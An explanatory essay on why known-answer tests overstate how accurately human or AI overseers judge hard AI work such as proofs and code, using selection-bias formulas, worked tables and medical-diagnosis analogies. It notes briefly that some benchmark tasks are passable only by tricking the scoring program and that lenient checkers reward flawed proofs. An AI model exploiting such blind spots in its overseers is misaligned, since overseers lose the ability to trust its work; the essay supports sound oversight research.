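# Why known-answer tests overstate an overseer's accuracy on the hardest cases

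## What does a known-answer test of an overseer measure?

An overseer is a person, an AI model or a combination of the two that judges whether a piece of AI work is correct. The work might be a mathematical proof, a change to a computer program or an answer to a legal question. The system or person that made the work is the producer. To measure an overseer's accuracy with a known-answer test, a tester gathers pieces of work, finds out which are correct without telling the overseer, and counts how many of the overseer's verdicts are right. People then use the score to decide how far to trust the overseer with work that nobody else has checked.

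### Who judges AI work

AI companies hire large numbers of people to rate their models' output. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, this is in effect editorial work, because the companies want people who can judge whether a text is clear and accurate. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the startup Mercor, which sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Technical work calls for specialists, who are slow and expensive. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI judges find mistakes in difficult mathematics, required more than 500 hours of human labor to label the steps of AI-written solutions.

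AI judges cost far less than human ones and now do much of the checking. In software, people and AI often review work together. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team at the AI company Anthropic that tries to minimize human review time without increasing the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo. AI reviewers read the code, and people approve changes according to risk. Anthropic also sells Claude Ship, a service whose agents can approve changes themselves, though the company warns that the service may miss bugs (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*).

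An overseer's mistakes matter most directly in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, rewards a model for output that human raters prefer. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) expected this method to start failing once models took on tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably, because human ability to evaluate does not improve with AI progress. Replacing the raters with an AI judge makes training depend on the judge's accuracy instead. A proof often has no final number to compare with an answer key, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to check proofs and used its judgments to train another to write them. Whenever such a checker accepts a flawed proof, it rewards the model that wrote it.

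People also use accuracy to decide whether to rely on a system at all. In *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), humans rechecked a random 20% of an AI verifier's verdicts. The researchers accepted the verifier's verdicts on the whole set if the humans disagreed with no more than 20% of the ones they rechecked. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye of the research group Epoch AI graded AI output by the standards they apply to human staff. The group now partly automates making basic charts because one model usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

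### One test, step by step

An item is one task and one piece of work submitted for it. Two proofs of the same theorem are two items, since one may be right and the other wrong. An item's ground truth is the correct verdict on it, which the tester must obtain independently of the overseer. An item is a known-answer item if the tester has its ground truth and the overseer does not.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models this way in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They took Olympiad-level problems from three existing collections, each problem with several proofs written by language models. Human experts had already graded the proofs, in two of the collections on a scale from 0 to 7, and Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 as correct. They showed each AI judge a problem and a proof without the grade, asked whether the proof was correct or incorrect,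 and compared the answers with the experts' grades. The judges scored between 76.6% and 87.7% on balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones.

An overseer's score on a known-answer test depends on the whole setup, including the instructions it is given. When Naik and colleagues switched to a prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking, the judges began to reject correct proofs, and the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models, fell by 27.3%.

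The ground truth needs as much care as the verdicts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) advises that the people who supply it should ideally not see the overseer's output, because a rater who has seen a verdict may drift toward it, which would inflate the overseer's measured accuracy. A program or one careful person can establish the ground truth for an objective matter, such as whether a file has the right format, but the paper calls for several raters on matters of quality or tone, where people disagree.

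Some tests have no ground truth in the strict sense. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares AI judges with labels that include human and AI preferences, so it reports "reference-label accuracy". *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if nobody knows how reliable the human labelers are, one human label per item is generally not enough to determine the true accuracy. Repeated labels, or an expert who settles disputes, can help.

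### Four measures of accuracy

An overseer can go wrong by rejecting correct work or by accepting wrong work, and a single figure can hide which of these is happening. Four measures are in common use:

- The acceptance rate is the share of correct work that the overseer accepts.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong work that the overseer rejects.
- Overall accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
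- Precision is the share of accepted work that is in fact correct.

The plain names avoid confusion, because papers use the standard terms differently. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the acceptance rate the "true positive rate", so a false negative there is a correct answer that the judge rejects. Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for a flawed proof that the judge accepts. In studies where the overseer's job is to point out individual errors, the catch rate is the share of true errors that the overseer finds, and precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses "precision" in this sense.

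Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect work in the test. If 90% of the items are correct, an overseer that accepts everything scores 90% even though it catches no errors. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the acceptance rate and the catch rate, gives the same overseer 50%.

Precision depends on the mix too, and it is the figure that matters to anyone who uses the accepted work. Write *s* for the share of work that is correct, *a* for the acceptance rate and *c* for the catch rate. The overseer accepts a fraction *sa* of all items rightly and a fraction (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) wrongly, so

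precision = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)].

Take an overseer with an acceptance rate of 90% and a catch rate of 90%, and give it 1,000 items. Its overall accuracy is 90% whatever the mix. Its precision is not:

| Share of work that is correct | Correct items accepted | Wrong items accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
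| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

The overseer is equally good in every row. When only a tenth of the work is correct, there are nine wrong items for every correct one, so if the overseer lets through 10% of the wrong items, it accepts as many wrong items as correct ones. To reach 90% precision there while accepting the same share of correct items, it would need a catch rate of about 98.9%.

Producers usually get fewer hard tasks right, so an overseer's precision can fall on hard work even if its acceptance and catch rates hold steady. Precision measured in a test also may not hold in use if the share of correct answers differs. Zhou and colleagues gave their judges four correct and four incorrect answers from each producer on each problem wherever they could. This is a sensible way to estimate the two rates, but a precision figure from an evenly split test would apply only to evenly split work.

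In practice nobody knows *s* for unchecked work, though the two rates offer a way to estimate it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction. If the overseer accepts a share *p* of the items, then

*s* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*a* + *c* − 1).

In the table's third row the overseer accepts 180 items of 1,000, and the formula duly returns 10%.

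The correction works only if the rates from the test also hold on the work in question, and a modest error in them can badly distort the estimated precision. Suppose the catch rate was 90% in the test but is really 70% on a pile of 1,000 items, of which 100 are correct. The overseer accepts 90 correct items and 270 wrong ones, so its precision is 25%. A tester who sees 360 acceptances and trusts the 90% figure would estimate that 32.5% of the work is correct and put precision at about 81%. The tester could not detect this mistake from the number of acceptances.

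### Hard for whom, and hard in what way

An item's difficulty for a given overseer is the chance that the overseer gives a wrong verdict on it. A frontier item is one at or beyond the limit of what the overseer can judge reliably. Both definitions depend on the overseer, so an item at one person's frontier may be routine for another.

How hard a question is depends partly on who answers it. The experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) needed people who would find its questions hard. Without AI help, one of five participants scored 84% on a set of exam questions, against 57% for the other four. On a second task, with five different people answering questions about long stories, one scored 89%, against 49% for the rest. The researchers left both high scorers out of the results. The participants were answering questions,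 not judging someone else's answers, but the difficulty of judging also depends on the person. Circumstances matter too. A reader would ordinarily need 15 to 30 minutes for each story, and the researchers made the task hard by allowing five.

Work that is hard to do can be easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take enormous computation, but anyone who has the factors can confirm them with one multiplication. A large code base written by an AI model is hard to check, even if the model wrote it easily. Leike gives the example of a program with many subtle bugs that people cannot reliably find. He thinks evaluating is easier than producing in most fields, but acknowledges exceptions.

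The difference matters for reading the evidence because researchers rarely know the chance that an overseer will err on a particular item, so they have to sort items by something else. Zhou and colleagues rate a problem's difficulty by how often a group of AI models solves it. This measures how hard the problem is to solve. It may track how hard the answers are to check, but researchers have to show that link for each kind of work.

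### Average accuracy and accuracy on the hardest items

An overseer is by definition least accurate on its hardest items, but how much less accurate it is and whether the test includes those items are empirical questions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), for instance, AI judges agreed with the reference less often on hard items than on easy ones. If testers find known answers mainly among items that are easy to check, their tests will contain few of the hardest items or none.

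One complaint is that known-answer tests overstate the overseer's average accuracy across all the work it judges. Another is that they overstate its accuracy on the hardest items. These complaints are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other.

Imagine 1,000 items, of which 900 are easy and 100 hard, and an overseer that is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its true average accuracy is 91.5%. What a test reports depends on which items go into it:

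| Items in the test | Score | Compared with true average (91.5%) | Compared with hard items (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 95% | 3.5 points too high | 35 points too high |
| Same mix as the work | 91.5% | exact | 31.5 points too high |
| Half easy, half hard | 77.5% | 14 points too low | 17.5 points too high |

Hard items are only a tenth of the work here, so a test that leaves them all out still gives a score close to the overseer's average accuracy. But anyone who relied on that score for a hard item would be badly misled. With a representative mix, the test score equals the overseer's average accuracy, which is still far above its accuracy on hard items. Even a test with five times the normal proportion of hard items overstates the overseer's accuracy on those items, although its score is below the overseer's average.

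The two complaints also need different evidence. To check whether a test overstates average accuracy, a researcher can draw a random sample of all the work, establish the correct answer for every item in it, however much effort that takes, and compare the overseer's accuracy on the sample with the test score. This sample gives a much less precise estimate of accuracy on the hardest items. With the mix above, 200 random items would include only about 20 hard ones, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 20 items has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way.

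## Why would items with known answers be easier than the rest?

A tester can use an item only if somebody can establish its ground truth. In his 2023 talk, Leike explained why this makes oversight of hard work difficult to measure. In his view, a good test task comes from the real world, so that the result is about something people want done. It is also too hard for people to judge directly, because otherwise they need no help. Finally, it has ground truth, or some other way to find out whether the help worked. Leike called the conflict between these demands "the whole problem". If people cannot judge a real task, they usually do not have the correct verdict on it either.

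A test item should come from real work, be hard to judge unaided, and have a known answer. Any two of these demands are easy to meet if the third is dropped. School homework is real work with an answer key, but a teacher can mark it unaided. A puzzle built backward from its solution can be very hard and have a known answer, but nobody needs it solved. A claimed proof of an open conjecture is real and hard, but the tester has no known answer to compare the verdict with.

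Leike recommended planting flaws in real answers, a method another researcher had devised. He also mentioned sandwiching, in which the tester picks tasks that are too hard for the overseer but not for experts. Bowman and colleagues used this design in their experiment. Sandwiching works because the tester knows more than the overseer, but as Leike pointed out, it is limited to tasks that have trusted human experts.

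A known-answer test can include only items for which someone has obtained the correct verdict. Whatever makes a verdict hard to obtain, such as great length, a subtle error or a shortage of people who know the field, also tends to make the overseer err. The items in the test are therefore easier for the overseer, on average, than the items left out, and the score is too high. This argument is weakest in its assumption that the same things cause trouble for the tester and the overseer. That assumption is often plausible, but it is empirical and can be false.

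### How hard items drop out of a test

An item can have a known answer only if someone has worked it out. In the First Proof project, mathematicians pose research problems that they have solved but not published, and experts referee the proofs that AI systems write. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for problems with a known proof of at most eight pages, from which came the batch's ten problems. The limit had been five pages in the first batch, and according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026) it was twelve in the third. The problems are hard. One took its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, although another was settled by a counterexample within an afternoon. But people had solved all of them, with proofs short enough for a referee to read. The AI systems' proofs were also limited, to twelve pages each, so the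 second batch could not test how well anyone judges a 200-page argument.

Researchers who care about problems without known answers face the same requirement. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, designed an AI judge for scientific discovery, where no automatic check exists and experts have little time. To test it, they had to use mathematics problems with known solutions, which they hid from the judge. They also used weaker AI models as judges to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the judge. Even then, whoever supplied the solution had been able to solve the problem. They used the judge on unsolved problems as well, and experts later confirmed the resulting proofs of three conjectures. These proofs are good evidence that the method is useful, but three confirmed successes do not give a catch rate.

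For wrong work to enter a known-answer test, someone must also have noticed the error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* introduced a test set of 100 mathematics papers containing 109 known errors. Its compilers searched for papers whose authors had posted a revised version with a comment saying that they had fixed a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. If an AI judge overlooks the same errors that people do, it will catch a larger share of the errors in this set than of all errors in published papers.

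Testers often also want experts to agree. The same paper turned First Proof's second batch into FirstProofGradingBench, a test for AI judges. The batch had produced 39 proofs from four AI systems, and two or three referees had given each proof one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The benchmark's makers discarded all ten proofs from one system because, they said, each contained many errors. Of the remaining 29, they kept a proof only if every referee rated it essentially flawless or every referee rated it major revisions or worse. That left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct.

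This rule mostly removed proofs that the referees agreed should pass. First Proof counts minor revisions as a pass, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists every referee's rating. Of the 13 proofs removed, seven had a unanimous rating of minor revisions, and five had a mixture of "flawless" and "minor revisions". The referees disagreed about whether the remaining one should pass. The rule discarded 13 of the 16 passing proofs and none of the 13 failing ones.

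Removing borderline passes probably made the set easier, because a proof with a repairable slip or a missing citation forces the overseer to decide whether the defect is serious. It also cut the share of correct proofs from 55% to 19%, which changes any precision figure. But discarding the error-ridden system removed easy items, since the referees had unanimously rejected nine of its ten proofs, some of which included statements that they were incomplete. The net effect on difficulty is therefore unclear. The 16 remaining proofs are not trivial, since the paper's own AI judge missed about a third of their errors in a single run.

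Experts disagreed less than one might expect in the second batch. The referees split on the four-level scale for 9 of the 39 proofs, or 23%, and only one split crossed the line between passing and failing. Two referees asked for minor revisions to that proof and one for major revisions, although they considered the arguments correct. Their complaints were about excessive length, misleading citations and a word used throughout without a definition. The referees had a more mathematical dispute over a proof about matroids, which are abstract models of independence. The proof relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for ways to prove it, and debated whether the gap called for major revisions or rejection.

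This level of agreement counts against a strong version of the selection argument, because experts did reach a verdict on every research-level proof they received. But they had advantages they would lack with an open problem. Each problem already had a human solution, and the referees repeatedly compared the AI proofs with it in their reports. The referees came from lists suggested by the problems' authors, met in person, and could ask each other mathematical questions. Their agreement shows that experts can judge new proofs of theorems that someone has already proved, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge proofs of statements nobody has proved.

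Checking answers by computer removes the need for experts to agree, but it restricts the choice of task. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes two earlier benchmarks of unsolved mathematics, one with 101 problems and one with 50. Both include only problems whose solution is a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test by computer. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so they cannot appear in either benchmark.

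*OEIS Open* gets around this by requiring a proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The benchmark can therefore include general statements, provided they can be expressed using the definitions in Lean's mathematical library. Its conjectures come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences by way of an earlier team, which began with 2,649 open conjectures and asked an AI model to choose 500 that were non-trivial, interesting but not famous, and good candidates for automated proving. Eight of these dropped out for technical reasons. For 47% of the remaining 492, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and Adamczewski concludes that most have probably received little attention. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 for at most $50 per attempt, so many were within reach. An overseer tested on these proofs would face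 new results, but almost all of them would be about whole numbers and elementary operations on them.

Hard items are also left out because they cost more to make. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, observe that benchmark designers typically select tasks that are clearly answerable and have verifiable answers, rather than sampling at random. They also argue that the cost of making an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because so few people can write the hardest ones. Their economic model assumes this, and they did not measure it, but First Proof gives an idea of the scale, since grading 39 proofs took about 30 expert mathematicians.

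When labels are hard to obtain, people may discard the items that remain uncertain. Nie and colleagues did this when they trained their judge to tell serious errors from harmless ones. They had an AI model that could see the reference answer judge each suspected error in a wrong solution five times. They labeled the error as serious if the model judged it serious at least three times, and discarded the other suspected errors. This is a sensible way to keep doubtful labels out of training data, but a test built the same way would leave out the errors whose seriousness is hardest to settle.

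### How far selection moves the score

A short calculation gives the size of the bias. For each item, let *A* be the overseer's accuracy, the chance that its verdict is right, and let *q* be the item's checkability, the chance that the tester can obtain ground truth with acceptable effort. The overseer's true accuracy is mean(*A*), the average of *A* over all the work.

A test does not weight all items equally. An item with a checkability of 80% is forty times as likely to enter the test as one with a checkability of 2%. In a large test, the score therefore settles at a weighted average:

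measured accuracy = mean(*qA*) / mean(*q*).

Subtracting the true accuracy gives

measured − true = [mean(*qA*) − mean(*q*) × mean(*A*)] / mean(*q*) = Cov(*A*, *q*) / mean(*q*).

Cov(*A*, *q*), the covariance of accuracy and checkability, is positive if the overseer tends to be more accurate on items whose answers the tester can get. The test then overstates the overseer's average accuracy. If the covariance is negative, the test understates average accuracy, and if it is zero, the score is right on average.

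The formula also shows that the share of work with known answers does not alone determine the bias. Halving every item's checkability halves both the covariance and the mean, so the bias stays the same. A test on a random 1% of the work gives an unbiased score, but one that covers 90% can still be misleading if it leaves out the hardest 10%.

The derivation assumes that the tester's chance of getting the answer does not depend on the overseer's verdict. This assumption would fail if, for example, people investigated only the work the overseer rejected. The same formula applies to the catch rate if the averages include only wrong items, and to the acceptance rate if they include only correct ones.

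In an example with invented numbers, an overseer reviews 10,000 items, of which 60% are routine, 30% are hard and 10% are frontier items. The overseer's accuracy is 95% on routine items, 80% on hard items and 55% on frontier items. The share whose answers can be checked is 80%, 30% and 2%, respectively.

| Group | Items | Overseer's errors | Items with known answers | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
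| Routine | 6,000 | 300 | 4,800 | 240 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 600 | 900 | 180 |
| Frontier | 1,000 | 450 | 20 | 9 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,720 | 429 |

The overseer is right on 8,650 of the 10,000 items, so its true accuracy is 86.5%. On the 5,720 items with known answers, it is right 5,291 times, so its measured accuracy is 92.5%. The formula gives the same gap, because the covariance (0.0343) divided by the mean checkability (0.572) is 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

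The six-point gap means that the overseer makes errors on 13.5% of the work, compared with 7.5% of the test. The gap is larger on frontier items, where the 92.5% score overstates the overseer's accuracy by 37.5 points. These items account for a third of all the overseer's errors but only 0.35% of the test, so a test of 500 items would contain fewer than two of them on average.

Getting more answers for frontier items would, by itself, do little to correct the test's average. If the tester raised their checkability from 2% to 30%, the same as for hard items, the average would be about 90.8%, still more than four points too high, because routine items would still be overrepresented. But the tester would learn more about the frontier group, which would now supply 300 known answers instead of 20.

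### Selective labels and missing data

Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for decades in other settings. Machine learning researchers usually call it the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, so accuracy on released defendants may be a poor guide to accuracy on all defendants. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most.

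De-Arteaga and colleagues also showed how a test can miss a model's errors. They used records from a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a call worker decides that a case deserves investigation. In a partly simulated version of the data, they set the outcomes so that workers' confident decisions to screen out cases were correct. A model trained only on investigated cases then did badly on those screened-out cases, but this showed up only when the test included cases that had not been investigated. With the real outcomes, they found no such gap between the tests in overall performance, probably because workers had confidently screened out only a few cases. This bias can arise wherever labels are selective, but its size has to be measured in each setting.

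The comparison with AI oversight is imperfect because the hidden cases in the hotline study included many that were easy for people, since the workers were confident about them. In tests of overseers, the hidden items are supposed to be the hard ones. So although the structure is the same, the bail and hotline research cannot show the direction of the bias for an overseer.

Whether the tester can correct the score statistically depends on why the labels are missing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) treats selective labels as a special case of missing data. Labels are "missing at random" if, among items with the same recorded features, those with labels are no different from those without. Despite the name, labels can still be much rarer for some kinds of items than for others. Suppose the tester records each proof's field and length, and finds that long proofs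 seldom have known answers. If long proofs with known answers are no easier for the overseer than other long proofs in the same field, the tester can correct the score by giving the ones with known answers more weight.

The correction also requires every kind of item to have some chance of getting a label, a condition statisticians call positivity. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels often violate it. For example, some defendants are ineligible for bail by law, so no judge releases anyone like them. Similarly, if nobody can tell whether very long proofs in some new field are correct, giving other proofs more weight won't supply the missing information.

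Labels are missing *not* at random if the reason they are missing is related to the outcome in a way that the recorded features do not capture. This is a natural concern when testing an overseer. Two proofs can have the same field, length and author, and differ only in that one contains a flaw that is very hard to see. The flaw makes it harder for experts to settle on a verdict and makes the overseer more likely to be wrong, but it does not appear in the tester's records. Ulichney and Coston note that whether labels are missing at random cannot be tested directly with the available data. A tester has to defend the assumption that they are, using knowledge of how the labels came about.

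Without any such assumption, a known-answer test only loosely limits what the overseer's average accuracy could be. In the example above, 4,280 of the 10,000 items have no known answer. The overseer's true accuracy could be anywhere from 52.9%, if it were wrong on all of them, to 95.7%, if it were right on all of them. Both extremes are unlikely, but the test results alone do not rule them out.

### When the argument fails

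The argument assumes that items that are hard for the overseer to judge also tend to be items whose answers are hard for the tester to get. But some methods give the tester the answer without requiring them to overcome whatever makes the item hard for the overseer. A weather forecaster's predictions can all be checked the next day, however difficult they were to make, and Lean can check a formal proof that no human could follow. These methods do not make the set of tasks representative, as the conjectures in *OEIS Open* show, but within that set, hard items are not excluded merely because they are hard to judge.

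Test designers also choose hard problems on purpose. Before choosing its ten problems, First Proof had contributors try their candidates on several leading AI models. It dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Such a test may well be harder than an overseer's everyday work, so the overseer could score below its everyday average and still do better on the test than on true frontier items. The trial runs also selected problems that were hard to solve, and the proofs of such problems may not be hard to judge.

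Faulty answers and defective tasks can also lower the score. If the tester's label for an item is wrong, an overseer that judges the item correctly loses a point. Suppose an overseer is right on 90% of items, and 20% of the tester's labels are wrong, independently of the overseer's mistakes. Its measured accuracy will be 74%. If such faults are concentrated among the items that look hardest, the overseer will appear to do worse on hard work than it really does.

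Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, found many faults in exactly that place. Terminal-Bench sets computer tasks for AI agents and scores the results automatically. Of 639 scored tasks in the records for its third version, 125 had defeated every agent that tried them honestly. The researchers went through each one, checking whether the task author's own solution passed, whether technical breakdowns explained most of the failures, and whether an agent could trick the scoring program. They sorted the tasks as follows:

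| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Author's solution works, no disqualifying fault found | 78 |
| Not enough evidence that the task can be solved | 21 |
| Author's own solution fails | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns explain at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Passable only by tricking the scoring program | 4 |

So 47 of the 125 tasks (38%) could not support the claim that they were too hard for current agents. In one of them, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any substantial work. The evidence for the other 78 is also limited, because for 53 of them the records contain only one run of the author's solution.

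The study tested agents doing tasks, not overseers judging them, so it does not measure how far defects lower an overseer's score. But many tests of overseers take their ground truth from this kind of automatic scoring. If the scoring program wrongly fails a good solution, the tester will count the overseer's acceptance of it as a mistake. One of the benchmarks Adamczewski discusses dropped two problems in July 2026 because its checking programs might have rejected correct solutions.

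Defects can also make items look easy. In *OEIS Open*, a conjecture may be mistranslated into Lean, and Adamczewski expects that such errors usually make a problem easier to resolve. A second checking program rejected proofs of five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. Wrong labels can also inflate the overseer's measured accuracy. If experts and an AI judge miss the same subtle flaw, the test records the judge's error as a correct verdict.

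Opposite biases can cancel. In the three-group example, selection raised the score from 86.5% to 92.5%. If about 7% of the test's labels were wrong at random, the score would fall back to 86.5%. The tester would have the right average by accident and would still know almost nothing about accuracy on frontier items.

Removing doubtful items to fix bad labels can make the selection problem worse. The 21 Terminal-Bench tasks that lacked evidence of a solution may include broken tasks and some of the hardest valid ones. A tester who keeps only tasks with a proven solution will discard both.

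## How large is the gap in fields that have measured it?

The selection argument gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Some measurements come from two older fields, medical diagnosis and fingerprint examination, where researchers have studied how scores change with the choice of cases and the test conditions. Medical researchers compare diagnostic tests, including doctors' readings of scans, with biopsies and operations that reveal who was ill. Fingerprint examiners take tests on prints whose source the tester knows.

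### Verification bias

In medicine, sensitivity is the share of sick people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. If we treat illness as an error in the work, sensitivity is the catch rate and specificity is the acceptance rate.

To measure either rate, researchers need a reference standard, a more reliable examination that shows who is ill. This is often a biopsy or an operation, which doctors rarely perform without a reason. The reason is often a positive result on the test being studied, so researchers find out who is ill mainly among the patients that test flagged. In 1983, Begg and Greenes called the resulting distortion verification bias and proposed a correction for it.

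Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan flagged 50 of the 55 with disease (91%) and cleared 35 of the 60 without it (58%). Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that people who had a biopsy were as likely to have the disease as people with the same scan result who did not have one. On that assumption, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have the disease. The scan's estimated sensitivity then falls from 91% to 57%, and its specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

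The same bias pushed the two rates in opposite directions. It also made overall accuracy look worse than it was, since the scan was right for 74% of the people with biopsies but for about 83% of all 500. The covariance formula in the previous section does not cover this case, because here the scan result affects who gets a biopsy. If a company closely investigated the work its AI judge rejects but spot-checked little of what the judge accepts, the judge's catch rate would likewise look too high and its acceptance rate too low.

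*Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes an extreme case, a study of appendicitis in 1,366 children, all of whom had had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%, so it appeared useless for telling who had appendicitis. But children without that pain rarely had surgery, so the study could not count the healthy children who were correctly spared an operation because they lacked it.

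The correction works poorly if the tester finds few missed cases. In the scan example, it depends heavily on the five people who had disease despite a normal scan. If the 40 biopsies had found only one such person, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correction, with no missed cases among the women examined. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%. For an AI overseer, a missed case is wrong work that it accepted and somebody later found to be wrong, which is probably the scarcest kind of known-answer item.

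### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias matches the selection argument more closely. It arises when the patients in a study are easier or harder to diagnose than the patients doctors see in practice. Suppose researchers compare people with advanced disease to healthy volunteers, groups that Kohn and colleagues call the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". Advanced disease is easier to detect, which raises sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have other conditions that resemble the disease, which raises specificity.

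Leaving out ambiguous test results can have the same effect. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a pooled analysis of heart scans, some of which had unreadable segments. When the researchers counted unreadable results as errors, the scans scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Other methods, including leaving those results out, gave scores between 0.96 and 0.99.

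Pavlou and colleagues also compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. A study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enroll patients this way reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of at least 91.8%. They may have left out complicated patients, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as the skill of the people scanning, so selection may not explain all of the 30-point difference in sensitivity.

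### Two large comparisons of medical studies

A fairer approach is to compare many studies of the same test and check whether those with a particular design flaw report better results. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) did this in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, using 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight of the paper's quality criteria.

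They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two rates in one number. As Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003) define it in *The diagnostic odds ratio*, it is the odds of a positive result among sick people divided by the odds of a positive result among healthy people. This is the same as

odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

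A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, and a useless test has an odds ratio of 1. The *relative* diagnostic odds ratio is the odds ratio in studies with a flaw divided by the odds ratio in studies of the same test without that flaw. A value above 1 means the flawed studies report better accuracy.

Lijmer and colleagues found a relative odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that recruited sick people and a separate control group, compared with studies that tested the patients who come to a clinic. A threefold increase in the odds ratio can correspond to a much smaller increase in accuracy, because odds ratios grow very quickly as accuracy approaches 100%. For example, a flawed study that reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 81. If that is three times too high, the odds ratio should have been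 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each if the two are equal. The study would then overstate each by about six percentage points.

One member of that team helped lead a larger follow-up, published in 2006. It covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, which are pooled analyses of studies on the same question, and it used none of the meta-analyses from the 1999 work. The researchers picked out 15 features of study design, dropped two that too few studies had reported, and estimated the effects of the other 13 together. The table converts the main results of both comparisons in the same way, as an illustration:

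| Feature of the study | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | Rate without the feature, if a study with it reports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients and separate controls (1999) | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 84% (81–86%) |
| Different reference tests for positive and negative results (1999) | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 86% (83–88%) |
| Severe cases and healthy controls (2006) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 80% (60–92%) |
| Patients not enrolled one after another (2006) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 88% (86–90%) |
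| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test (2006) | 0.5 (0.3–0.9) | 93% (90–94%) |

The most dramatic figure, 4.9, has the weakest support. Its interval, 0.6 to 37.3, includes 1, so the data are compatible with no bias. They are also compatible with a modest bias in the opposite direction, or with one so large that a true rate of 60% is reported as 90%. Only five of the 487 studies, from two meta-analyses, had this design. The exaggeration was severe in one meta-analysis, on a laboratory test for bacterial infection, and much smaller in the other, on a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

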